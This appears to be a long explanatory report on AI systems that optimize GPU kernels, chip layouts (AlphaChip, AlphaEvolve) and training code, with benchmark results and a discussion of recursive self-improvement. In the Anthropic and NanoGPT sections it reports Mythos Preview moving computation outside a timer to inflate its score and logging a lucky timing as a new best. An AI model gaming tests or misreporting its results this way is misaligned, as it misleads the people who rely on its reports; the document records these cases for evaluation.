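Across NVIDIA's test cases, the correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware's speed limit was only 0.10. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch's and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware requires.

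On a fixed operation and chip, gains must shrink eventually. Suppose the baseline takes 500 microseconds and the limit is 100, and each new AI model removes half of the remaining excess:

| Version | Running time | Speedup over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 µs | – |
| First | 300 µs | 1.67x |
| Second | 200 µs | 1.50x |
| Third | 150 µs | 1.33x |
| Fourth | 125 µs | 1.20x |

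The speedups multiplied together can never exceed 5x, so later ones must get closer to 1x. A more capable model would approach the same limit in fewer steps.

The limit depends on how the operation is defined. It is based on the arithmetic in the reference program, and a better algorithm may need less. On the Muon task, some of the agents' kernels ran faster than the supposed limit because they used the smaller matrices, so Li and colleagues did not use NVIDIA's score. Changing the algorithm gives an AI system more room for improvement than choosing better tile sizes, but such changes are harder to find, and the new algorithm has its own hardware limit.

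### New chips and new models

Companies keep introducing new chips and model designs, so there is always more slow code to optimize. NVIDIA makes this argument for automating kernel work, and Meta built KernelEvolve for the same reason. Kernel work also influences later chips, since designers learn from it which operations need better hardware support.

This reply is correct about the amount of work, but it does not mean the gains compound. Suppose new code typically runs at 40% of a chip's maximum speed, and AI-written kernels raise that to 80%. When a chip with twice the maximum speed arrives, its first kernels again run at 40%, and AI again doubles their speed. Training on both chips is twice as fast as it would be without the AI-written kernels, but the improvement from one chip to the next is still twofold, as it would have been with untuned kernels.

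Faster kernel writing can still speed up progress. If engineers need six months to tune kernels for a new chip and agents need a week, the company gets the chip's full speed almost six months earlier. Researchers can also test a new model design fairly without waiting months for fast kernels, so they are less likely to reject a good design just because its first implementation is slow.

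## AI in chip design: circuit layout and arithmetic logic

Designing a better chip raises the maximum speed that its kernels can reach. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange large components on its TPUs since 2020, and has more recently used AlphaEvolve to rewrite their arithmetic circuits. Google has published little about how much either system improved the finished chips, and other researchers dispute whether AlphaChip is better than older methods.

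### From a circuit description to silicon

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a language such as Verilog, specifying what each circuit stores and calculates at every clock tick. A synthesis tool then translates this description into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. The tool also simplifies the logic, much as a compiler simplifies a program.

The next stage, physical design, sets the position of every component and the route of every connection. Most components are standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. A block of the chip also contains up to several hundred macros, which are much larger and mostly consist of memory. Engineers usually place the macros first, then software fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires. The company then sends the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

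AlphaEvolve works at the start of this process, on the Verilog code, and AlphaChip works on the placement of macros. Poorly placed macros lead to long wires, which use more power and delay signals. If a signal arrives too late for its clock tick, engineers have to change the design or run the chip more slowly. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), the *Nature* paper on AlphaChip, reports that designers spent months on such layouts and waited up to 72 hours for software to evaluate each one.

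### How AlphaChip places macros

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, and AlphaChip lays out one block at a time. It treats the netlist as a graph, in which the components are nodes and the connections are edges. To keep the graph small, it groups the standard cells into clusters. It then works as follows:

1. A neural network calculates a description of each component from its size, type and connections. Each edge combines the descriptions of the components it joins, and each component averages its edges. After several repetitions, a macro's description also reflects its surroundings.
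2. A second network, the policy, takes the first macro and assigns a probability to every position on a grid, ruling out those where the macro would not fit.
3. AlphaChip picks a position, places the macro and moves on to the next one.
4. After the last macro, a simpler program places the clusters of standard cells by treating the connections as springs that pull components together.
5. The training program scores the layout and adjusts the policy so that choices leading to high scores become more likely.

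This is reinforcement learning, and the score is the reward:

reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how much of the space for wires the layout would use, and density measures how tightly it packs the components. Their weights, λ and γ, were both 0.01 in the *Nature* experiments. To estimate the length of a connection, AlphaChip draws the smallest rectangle around its endpoints and adds the rectangle's width and height. For endpoints at (1, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 6), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7.

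The reward is only a substitute for what engineers care about, the power, speed and area of the finished block. *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) says that calculating those takes hours, or sometimes more than a day. That is too slow for a program that learns from many thousands of layouts.

AlphaChip can learn from earlier blocks before placing a new one. For the *Nature* results, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained the policy on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours. The pre-trained policy can place a new block in under a second without the further training, but the layout is usually worse.

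AlphaChip contains no language model, so improvements to Gemini do not improve it. Faster chips could speed up its training, but in the *Nature* experiments it trained on NVIDIA GPUs, not on the TPUs it was helping to design.

### The Nature results and Google's chips

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with layouts by Google's engineers and by RePlAce, an academic placement program. They reported that AlphaChip's layouts were "superior or comparable" to the human ones in all key metrics. The table gives the total power and wire length of the five blocks, and the average time by which each block's latest signal missed its deadline.

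| Method | Total power | Total wire length | Average delay of the latest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's engineers | 14.12 W | 201.9 m | 79 ps |
| RePlAce | 14.03 W | 191.3 m | 176 ps |
| AlphaChip | 13.59 W | 196.3 m | 55 ps |

AlphaChip's layouts used about 4% less power and 3% less wire than the engineers' layouts. Most of the power saving came from one block, and on two of the five blocks, AlphaChip's layouts used slightly more power than the engineers'. RePlAce's layouts had the shortest wires but much larger timing violations.

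Google put AlphaChip's layouts into real chips even before the paper appeared. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, give the number of blocks in each:

| Chip | Tape-out or adoption | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium (sixth-generation TPU) | October 2022 | 25 |
| Axion (general-purpose processor) | March 2024 | 7 |

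In September 2024, *Nature* published an addendum with more detail about the method. At the same time, Google DeepMind named the method AlphaChip in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* and released a pre-trained version. The article reports that AlphaChip's advantage over Google's engineers in wire length grew with each TPU generation, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

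None of these accounts gives the effect on a whole TPU. Shorter wires in 25 blocks should save some power, but without knowing how much power those blocks use, it is impossible to calculate how much cheaper AI training became.

### The replication by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, ran the most thorough outside test of AlphaChip. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* compares it with human layouts, simulated annealing, RePlAce and a commercial program from Cadence. The group published its first results in 2023 and a much larger set in a paper that a journal accepted in December 2025.

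Simulated annealing dates from the 1980s. It starts with any layout and repeatedly moves or swaps macros at random. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally keeps one that worsens it, to avoid getting stuck. The San Diego version runs 80 searches at once and periodically replaces the worst layouts with copies of the best eight.

Andrew Kahng, the group's senior member, initially welcomed Google's work. Nature Asia quotes his 2021 commentary, in which he hoped that such methods would help chips keep improving. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) reports that he later retracted the commentary. Kahng also co-created RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to have beaten.

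In the 2023 tests, simulated annealing and the commercial program did better than AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues replied that the tests had left out AlphaChip's main advantage, learning from earlier blocks. They compared this to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. The San Diego group then changed its tests to address their objections.

| Google's objection to the 2023 tests | In the 2025 tests |
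|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used the pre-trained version that Google released |
| 26 programs collecting experience for training, not 512 | 256 programs and longer running times |
| 8 GPUs, not 16 | Still 8, a number that Google researchers had used and recommended |
| Training stopped before the policy had finished learning | Up to 400 rounds, twice the number in Google's instructions |
| Designs for old 45- and 12-nanometre chip technology | Added 7-nanometre designs, including one from Google |

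The conclusion stayed much the same. Across three designs in three chip technologies, simulated annealing produced layouts with shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine cases and a better reward in six. AlphaChip's layouts had fewer timing problems than annealing's in more than half the cases. The commercial program's wires were shorter than AlphaChip's in all nine.

On Google's own 7-nanometre design, Cheng and colleagues got a better reward from AlphaChip than Google had published, which suggests they ran it correctly. Simulated annealing still did slightly better. On a version four times as large, with 532 macros, simulated annealing produced wires 12% shorter than AlphaChip's and took 10 hours of computing, while AlphaChip took 189.

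Google also objected that the commercial program was newer than AlphaChip and might contain ideas from it, so Cheng and colleagues tested the commercial program's 2019 version on one 7-nanometre design. Its wires were 4% longer than the newer version's but 13% shorter than AlphaChip's.

### Pre-training and the reward

Pre-training helped, but less than Google had reported. Goldie and colleagues write that on one processor design, an untrained policy needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. Cheng and colleagues found that pre-trained and untrained policies took about equally long on three versions of the same processor. On the design with 532 macros, however, training from scratch failed completely, while the pre-trained version succeeded. Google's objection therefore mattered for large blocks, although pre-training did not put AlphaChip ahead there either.

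The reward may be a bigger problem than the training. The table shows results for the largest of the three designs in 7-nanometre technology. "Cost" is the reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better, and "total delay" is the sum of the delays of all signals that arrive late.

| Method | Cost | Wire length | Power | Total delay | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.06 | 27.2 m | 1,402 mW | 629 ns | 113 h |
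| Simulated annealing | 1.14 | 26.9 m | 1,402 mW | 941 ns | 10 h |
| Commercial program | 1.54 | 23.3 m | 1,343 mW | 225 ns | 1 h |
| RePlAce | 1.59 | 26.2 m | 1,387 mW | 820 ns | 0.6 h |
| Human expert | 1.61 | 24.6 m | 1,354 mW | 193 ns | – |

AlphaChip's layout scores best on the cost function used as its reward, and the human expert's scores worst. Yet the human layout has shorter wires, uses less power and has less than a third of AlphaChip's total delay. AlphaChip optimized its reward successfully, but the reward was a poor measure of layout quality. A stronger learning method would not fix this, and could even produce worse chips by optimizing the same reward further.

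Cheng and colleagues measured the mismatch on 30 AlphaChip layouts of another design. When two of these layouts are picked at random, the one with the better reward has shorter wires about 70% of the time, but better worst-case timing only about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Goldie and colleagues had replied to a similar result in 2023 that substitute measures in machine learning are often only weakly related to the real goal. All 30 layouts also had fairly good rewards, so the reward may still help reject bad layouts.

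Timing also varied greatly by chance. In nine runs of AlphaChip on the same design, without pre-training, the total delay ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, while power varied by less than 1%. Some of the timing gains on the five TPU blocks in the *Nature* paper could therefore be due to chance.

The table also gives an idea of how much power a better placement can save. The commercial program's wires are 15% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its layout uses only 4% less power, because much of a chip's power is used outside these wires.

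### Markov's critique and Nature's investigation

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, made broader accusations in his 2024 article. He argued that the *Nature* paper withheld details needed to repeat the work, compared AlphaChip with weak versions of older methods, and tested too few blocks. He also suggested that Google might use AlphaChip mainly to support its own product, on blocks where a mediocre layout does no harm.

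Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and Google has every reason to want the best layouts. They write that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after its layouts scored better than the engineers' on the team's own measures. This is a reasonable argument that the layouts were good enough, but it doesn't rule out that another program could have matched them.

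Later tests have weakened one of Markov's criticisms. Before AlphaChip starts, Google's procedure groups the standard cells using a rough layout from commercial software. In the 2023 tests, this information improved some results by 7–10%, and Markov argued that the *Nature* paper should have disclosed it. Goldie and colleagues later found no loss of quality without it, and in the 2025 San Diego tests it gave no benefit on a 7-nanometre design.

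Both sides have interests in the outcome. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending AlphaChip, their own invention. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and had co-authored a study at Google that found simulated annealing better than AlphaChip. An internal committee decided that the study's data did not support its conclusions, and Google declined to publish it.

A researcher whom Google had dismissed also made allegations of fraud in a lawsuit, and Markov repeated them. According to a court declaration that Goldie and colleagues quote, the researcher had told a Google investigator that he had no evidence for his suspicion. *Nature* investigated the paper in 2023 and 2024. Its editor concluded that there was "little that actually needs correcting", and the journal published the addendum instead of a correction. Markov replied that the addendum resolved none of his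 main concerns.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can run AlphaChip's public code and the pre-trained version on public designs, and the San Diego results come from such tests. Cheng and colleagues have released their code and data, and other researchers have repeated their annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the *Nature* claims.

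Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is a private comparison from May 2020. It covered layouts of 20 TPU blocks produced by AlphaChip, Google's engineers and two leading commercial programs. The engineers responsible for the blocks ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat the other on 15, lost on one and tied on four. AlphaChip also produced the best layout more often than the engineers did.

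This is a better test than a comparison of rewards, because experts judged the final measurements. But Google has not released the blocks, the layouts or the names of the programs, citing licences that forbid public comparisons with commercial software. When Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance, Google did not provide any.

The public and private results could both be right. AlphaChip had trained on TPU blocks, so it may do better on new TPU blocks than on other designs. The San Diego tests also followed the *Nature* method, which used an older program to place standard cells. Google now recommends a better program, DREAMPlace, so the tests do not measure the best version Google could use today. They do show that AlphaChip has no general advantage over good older methods, which also need far less computing. For one 45-nanometre design,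 simulated annealing used about one twenty-fourth as much computing as AlphaChip.

Other researchers are still developing reinforcement learning for macro placement. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with being the first to treat it as a reinforcement-learning problem. The paper notes that a good layout depends on many things besides wire length, including power delivery and the space around each macro. It therefore favours learning the reward from experts' layouts, which addresses the weakness in AlphaChip's reward more directly than extra training would.

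### AlphaEvolve's changes to TPU circuits

AlphaEvolve changes the circuit itself instead of its layout. In the 2025 white paper, Novikov and colleagues describe applying its evolutionary search to the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily. The goal was to reduce its area and power consumption without changing what it calculated.

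AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite of a circuit's code that removed unnecessary bits. Suppose a circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers. The largest possible result, 255 × 255 = 65,025, fits in 16 bits. If the code sets aside 20 bits, four of them are always zero, and their wires and storage are unnecessary. TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU.

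The synthesis tools that Google runs later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been just as small and efficient without AlphaEvolve. The rewrite made the source code cleaner and showed that a language model could make a correct change to a TPU circuit, but it probably saved no computing power.

The circuit suits automatic search because its correctness can be defined exactly. Two 8-bit inputs have only 65,536 combinations, so a computer can test them all. Two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion, so engineers use software that proves two circuits equivalent without trying every case. Evaluators therefore don't have to allow for small rounding differences, as they do with GPU kernels. But a mistake is far more serious in a circuit, because Google can't fix a finished chip with an update as it can a faulty kernel.

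AlphaEvolve now has a regular role in TPU design. In the May 2026 review, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. This is probably a second, more important result, since it does not sound like the removal of a few unused bits. However, neither account identifies its circuit, and Google has not explained how they are related.

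The 2026 account gives no figures for area, power or speed, and doesn't address whether synthesis tools would have found the same design, as they did in 2025. Even a large improvement to one circuit may have a small effect on the chip. If the circuit takes up 10% of the chip's area and the new version is 20% smaller, the chip shrinks by 2%. Filling the freed space with more arithmetic units would speed up training only where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

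AlphaEvolve could contribute more to a feedback loop than AlphaChip because it runs on Gemini, and a better Gemini may find better circuits for the TPUs that train its successors. But Google has published only these two examples, without figures, so readers cannot tell whether the newer model found the larger saving.

### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google in 2022 and later founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to use AI to design chips and use those chips to build better AI. In a 2020 article, they had already suggested that machine learning could shorten chip design, with hardware and AI "each fueling advances in the other", and in the *Nature* paper they predicted a "symbiotic relationship" between the two.

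In *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, Mirhoseini says AlphaChip grew out of earlier work on assigning the parts of a neural network to different chips. The team chose chip placement in 2018 because it wanted a problem with more practical impact, and it worked closely with Google's TPU engineers from the start. The interviewer credits AlphaChip with contributing to four successive TPU generations.

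The founders' best argument is that faster layout would let engineers compare more architectures. Engineers choose a chip's overall architecture early, when they can only estimate how well each option will work. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that evaluating one option accurately took months of human effort, which made broad comparisons impossible. If a layout takes six hours and evaluating it takes 72, a team could test more than 100 options a year, one after another. A better architecture could save much more than better placement within a fixed one.

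In that example, evaluation takes more than 90% of the time, so a faster layout program would hardly help. The company would also need to speed up evaluation or run many evaluations at once. Ricursive does not appear to have published measurements of a chip designed with its own tools, so the evidence for its approach is still mainly AlphaChip's record at Google.

### Why gains in hardware arrive late

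A TPU takes years to reach the data center. Goldie and Mirhoseini wrote in 2020 that designers had to guess what AI models would look like two to five years later. The AlphaChip project began in 2018, and its first layouts went to the factory in August 2020. Its layouts for Trillium went to the factory in October 2022, and Google announced that chip 19 months later, in May 2024. Google then had to install the chips in large numbers and spend months training a model on them.

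AlphaEvolve's tiling rule took days to find and worked on existing TPUs, so Google could start training a model with it right away. A new circuit can't be used for training until the rest of the chip is designed and the chip is manufactured and installed.

Companies partly make up for this delay by designing several chip generations at once. The three TPU tape-outs in Goldie and colleagues' list were 13 months apart, so a new set of improvements can arrive about once a year. But each improvement still takes several years to affect the AI that might find the next one, and an improvement that misses a tape-out may have to wait another year.

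The delay limits how fast such a loop could grow, even if it were strong. A return of 1.2 per round allows growth of up to 44% a year with a six-month delay, but less than 5% if it takes four years to get from starting a chip's design to finishing a model trained on it. If design takes two of those four years and AI cuts it to one, the delay falls to three years and maximum growth rises to about 6%. Manufacture, installation and model training would take up the other two years, and neither AlphaChip nor AlphaEvolve's circuit work shortens manufacture or installation.

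## AI agents that rewrite the training procedure

A change to the training procedure doesn't require a new chip, so a company can use it in its next training run. It can also save more compute than a faster kernel, because the hardware doesn't set a fixed limit on the savings.

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁴ operations and the chips perform 10¹⁸ a second, 40% of their maximum. The run takes 11.6 days. Perfect software would run the chips at full speed and cut this to 4.6 days, but no kernel could shorten it further. A new procedure that reaches the same loss with a quarter of the operations would cut the run to 2.9 days even with the old software, and a later procedure might need even fewer operations.

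*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) argues that if recursive self-improvement is going to compound, most of the compounding must come from better training methods, because every later run inherits them. That reason doesn't set training methods apart from faster kernels, which later runs also inherit, at least until the chip changes. The paper's stronger argument is that there is no known limit on how efficiently a model could learn.

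Improvements in learning are harder to verify than faster kernels. A faster kernel should give the same answer as the old one, so an evaluator can check a test case in a fraction of a second. A new training procedure produces a different model, and researchers have to train that model to find out how much it learns. Training is also partly random, so the same procedure ends at a slightly different loss each time. Averaging eight runs takes eight times as much compute and reduces this noise by a factor of only √8, or about 2.8. Even then, a real gain on a small model may disappear on a large one.

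### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic has given successive Claude models the same task: make a program that trains a small language model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and risks released with it, describes the set-up. The program runs only on a CPU. An expert's solution was four times as fast as the starting program, and Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to match it.

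In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It later found that the results had depended on which processor each test ran on. In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the test on one type of processor, with about 30 trials per model. Each trial's score is the speedup of its fastest version that passed every check.

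| Model | First published | June 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0x | 4.0x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x | 16.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34x | 30.8x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9x | 60.8x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8x | 50.7x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 32.6x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 69.6x |

With the re-run results, Anthropic lists 42.4x as the earlier value for Mythos Preview, but that model's system card gives 51.9x. The improvement was still large in the re-run, with Mythos Preview's average speedup about 15 times that of Opus 4. Mythos 5's average was only 14% higher than Mythos Preview's.

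The score depends on persistence as well as skill. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 because it typically judged its result good enough after one round of follow-up optimization and stopped. The estimate for people covers only a few hours of work, so it doesn't show how much an expert could speed up the program in a week.

Mythos Preview also cheated in some trials by moving the computation into a function that ran outside the timer, so that the timed part only looked up the result. Anthropic excluded these trials from the scores. By the time of Mythos 5.1, recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's automated research tests, and Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

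A 52x speedup on this program does not predict the same speedup for a production run. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the starting program uses 1% of the processor's maximum speed, a 52x speedup brings it to 52%. A production run that already uses 40% of its chips' maximum speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast unless the arithmetic it performs changes. Large teams have also spent years optimizing production code, and much of that code coordinates thousands of chips, which a program for one CPU doesn't have to do.

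The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all start from the same code. It shows that Claude has become much better at optimizing a small program with a clear goal. It is probably weaker evidence of better learning, because a model can score very well just by making the same calculations run faster.

### Autoresearch and Recursive's system

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, lets an agent change how a model learns as well as how fast the code runs. The agent edits one training file and may change anything in it, including the model design and the optimizer. It then trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU and measures the loss on text kept out of training (the validation loss). It keeps the edit if the loss has fallen, and then tries another.

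Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy’s Autoresearch* reports that an agent made 110 changes to nanochat, Karpathy's small language-model project, during a 12-hour run. The changes lowered validation loss by 0.5%, from 0.862415 to 0.858039, without lengthening training.

Many of the changes agents make to the training procedure only adjust numerical settings, and an agent that is free to edit all the code may still change little else. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which an agent's edits behaved like a search over settings and did worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two standard methods for such searches.

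Recursive, an AI company, built a larger system on the same principle. It pursues many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones, and checks apparent improvements for reward hacks and random variation. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports three new records:

| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train NanoChat for five minutes on one GPU | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
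| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds to reach a set loss | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench kernels | Score (1 is the hardware limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte is a form of validation loss that measures how well a model predicts text. With a perfect compression program, the older model's predictions would shrink a million bytes of text to about 117,200 bytes, and the new model's to about 113,900. The difference is only 2.8%, but extra training lowers the loss slowly, so closing that gap by training longer can take much more time. Recursive's solution reached the loss from Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the previous best solution.

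The previous best came from autoresearch@home, a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had worked on the same program. Recursive removed minor reward hacks from that solution before the comparison and averaged its results over ten random seeds.

Recursive's system made many changes, including to the model design, attention, the optimizer and the compiler settings. One of the largest gains came from a richer memory for the most recent text, which extended a mechanism already in the baseline. Training time is fixed at five minutes, so a program that runs faster can train on more text. The 1.3x speedup therefore combines faster execution with better learning.

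In another experiment, Recursive started its system from a plain model with a standard optimizer. The loss fell from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, almost five times the drop from the previous best result to Recursive's record. Most of this larger drop only brought the loss to a level that people and their agents had already reached. Recursive notes that the language models may have known many of the public techniques, so the system did not necessarily discover them independently.

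In a talk with the same title as the article, Richard Socher of Recursive distinguishes short optimization runs on nanochat, which he does not present as recursive self-improvement, from research systems that genuinely improve themselves (Socher, 2026).

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Recursive's gain was much smaller on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. By May 2025, contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to three minutes. The record was 79.7 seconds when Recursive entered, about 34 times as fast as the original time, and Recursive increased the speed by a further 3%.

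A 3% gain is small enough for lucky measurements to matter. In a separate optimization task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them labelled "grind" runs, in which it timed the same code repeatedly to get a better result. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. That false improvement of 1.4% is about half the size of Recursive's gain, so checks for random variation are essential in such a heavily optimized contest.

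In 2025, AI agents had trouble reproducing improvements that the contestants had already found. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) turned the contest into 19 tasks. In each, the agent received the program behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Some agents also received hints, ranging from pseudocode to descriptions like those in a research paper. Agents struggled even with detailed hints. According to a summary of the paper, the best agents recovered less than half of the human speedup.

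Newer models do much better without any hints. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports 153 runs with 18 models on the optimizer speedrun, a variant in which the aim is to reach the same loss in the fewest training steps. Contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the time each step takes doesn't count (Bakouch, *the era of (auto) research*, 2026). The variant therefore measures improvements in learning more directly than the original contest, but a method that saves steps could still use more computation overall if each step does more work.

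Each agent had eight GPUs, no internet access and up to several days. It started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. To claim a record, it had to run its program eight times and reach an average loss below 3.27859, a threshold that leaves roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record |
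|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Fable's best program needed 17% fewer steps than the starting program, but its lead over Opus 5 is less certain than the final results suggest. Fable worked for 8.7 days and Opus 5 for 2.9. After 24 hours they were 35 steps apart, while two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising run of each model, so the final results reflect what each model can do at its best rather than its typical performance.

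The models found similar ideas, but the strongest models gained more from them by experimenting carefully. They repeated borderline tests, dropped changes that had stopped helping, and returned to rejected ideas when the rest of the program changed. Fable found pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. Grok 4.5, by contrast, rejected a useful technique twice because of bugs in its own code.

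The winning programs combined techniques similar to ones in published research, and none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Combining known techniques can still save computation, and it has often improved training. But the models were recovering progress that people had already made, and even the best model did not reach the human record.

### AI4AI-Bench

Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench to test whether agents improve how a model learns or only how the training run goes. Its ten research projects each cover a different kind of training method, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, image generation and pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model to make it smaller.

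An agent has four hours on one GPU to improve a project's method, using a test that takes little compute to compare ideas. The benchmark then keeps only the agent's code, runs it from the beginning for up to 12 hours, and scores the resulting model with an evaluator the agent could not use. The original code goes through the same procedure, so the difference in results comes from the agent's changes and random variation.

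A score of 0.1 matches the original method, and 1 is the best value the measure allows. When an agent beats the original, the score is:

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement achieved ÷ improvement possible)

If the original model solves 40% of the problems in a test and the new one solves 55%, the agent has gained 15 of a possible 60 points and scores 0.325. For measures of how well a model predicts text, the benchmark first takes the logarithm, so that a large improvement to a very poor model doesn't count too much.

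Six AI models attempted every project, most at several levels of reasoning effort. Their average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, closing about a sixth of the gap between the original method and a perfect result. In 124 attempts, the agent made the method worse or produced no usable model.

Even a good researcher's scores on this benchmark would look low, because a score of 1 can mean solving every problem in a mathematics competition or predicting text without error, which is impossible. Chi and colleagues did not test human experts, so the benchmark doesn't show how far the agents fall short of them. They also did not test Claude Fable 5, the top performer in Prime Intellect's experiment.

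A separate language model sorted the 263 submissions that made a recognizable change by type of change. In 141 of them, the agent changed only details of the run, such as its length, its numerical settings or which saved model to keep. In the other 122, the agent also changed how the model learned, for example by altering the loss, the training signal or the rule for updating parameters. These 122 had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. But stronger models changed how the model learned more often, so these changes may not explain the whole difference.

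With more reasoning effort, agents made more ambitious changes. The share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

Some of the largest gains came from methods that do not improve learning in general. In one project, a small model trained on puzzles by reinforcement learning solved 17% of new ones. Several agents reached 100% by generating many puzzles, calculating the best move at every step, and training the model to imitate those moves. This works only for problems that a program can already solve. Excluding this project, submissions that changed how the model learned averaged 0.182, and the others averaged 0.128.

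In the pruning project, the original method produced a model with a perplexity of 53.4. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. One agent reduced perplexity to about 13 by changing how it chose which parameters to remove and then training the remaining ones to imitate the unpruned model. The original method involves no training, so part of the agent's improvement comes from using more computation.

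### From small models to large ones

A company that trains a very large model needs to know whether a change that helps a small model will still help at full size. The best evidence that changes found by agents help larger models comes from autoresearch. Karpathy reported in March 2026 that about 20 changes found on a 12-layer model also improved a 24-layer one. Together, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 on eight GPUs from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. But that run used only about 14 GPU-hours, and a production run on 10,000 chips for 100 days uses more than a million times as much chip time.

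An older kind of automated search produced Lion, an optimizer that Chi and colleagues mention. Google researchers discovered it by searching over small programs, and Google has used it to train a model for its search advertising. People selected and simplified the result, but Lion shows that a search on small tasks can find a rule that remains useful on larger ones.

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. However, Anthropic reported that the result did not transfer cleanly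 to production-scale models.

Anthropic saw a milder version of the same problem in its own research. When employees first began using Mythos Preview internally, they claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. On closer inspection, the contributions were real but smaller than, or different from, what the employees had first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea.

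Gains found in small experiments will probably shrink in larger training runs. A five-minute run favours changes that make a model learn quickly at the start, even if they would leave it worse after months of training. A new component may also help a small model do something that a larger one learns without it. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from its speedrun would scale or be useful in real training.

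A convincing test would compare the old and new procedures at several sizes. At each size, researchers would measure the compute multiplier, which is the compute the old procedure needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new one needs. The table shows how two hypothetical changes could look equally good in the test that uses the least compute.

| Operations in the old run | Multiplier for change A | Multiplier for change B |
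|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.30 | 1.30 |
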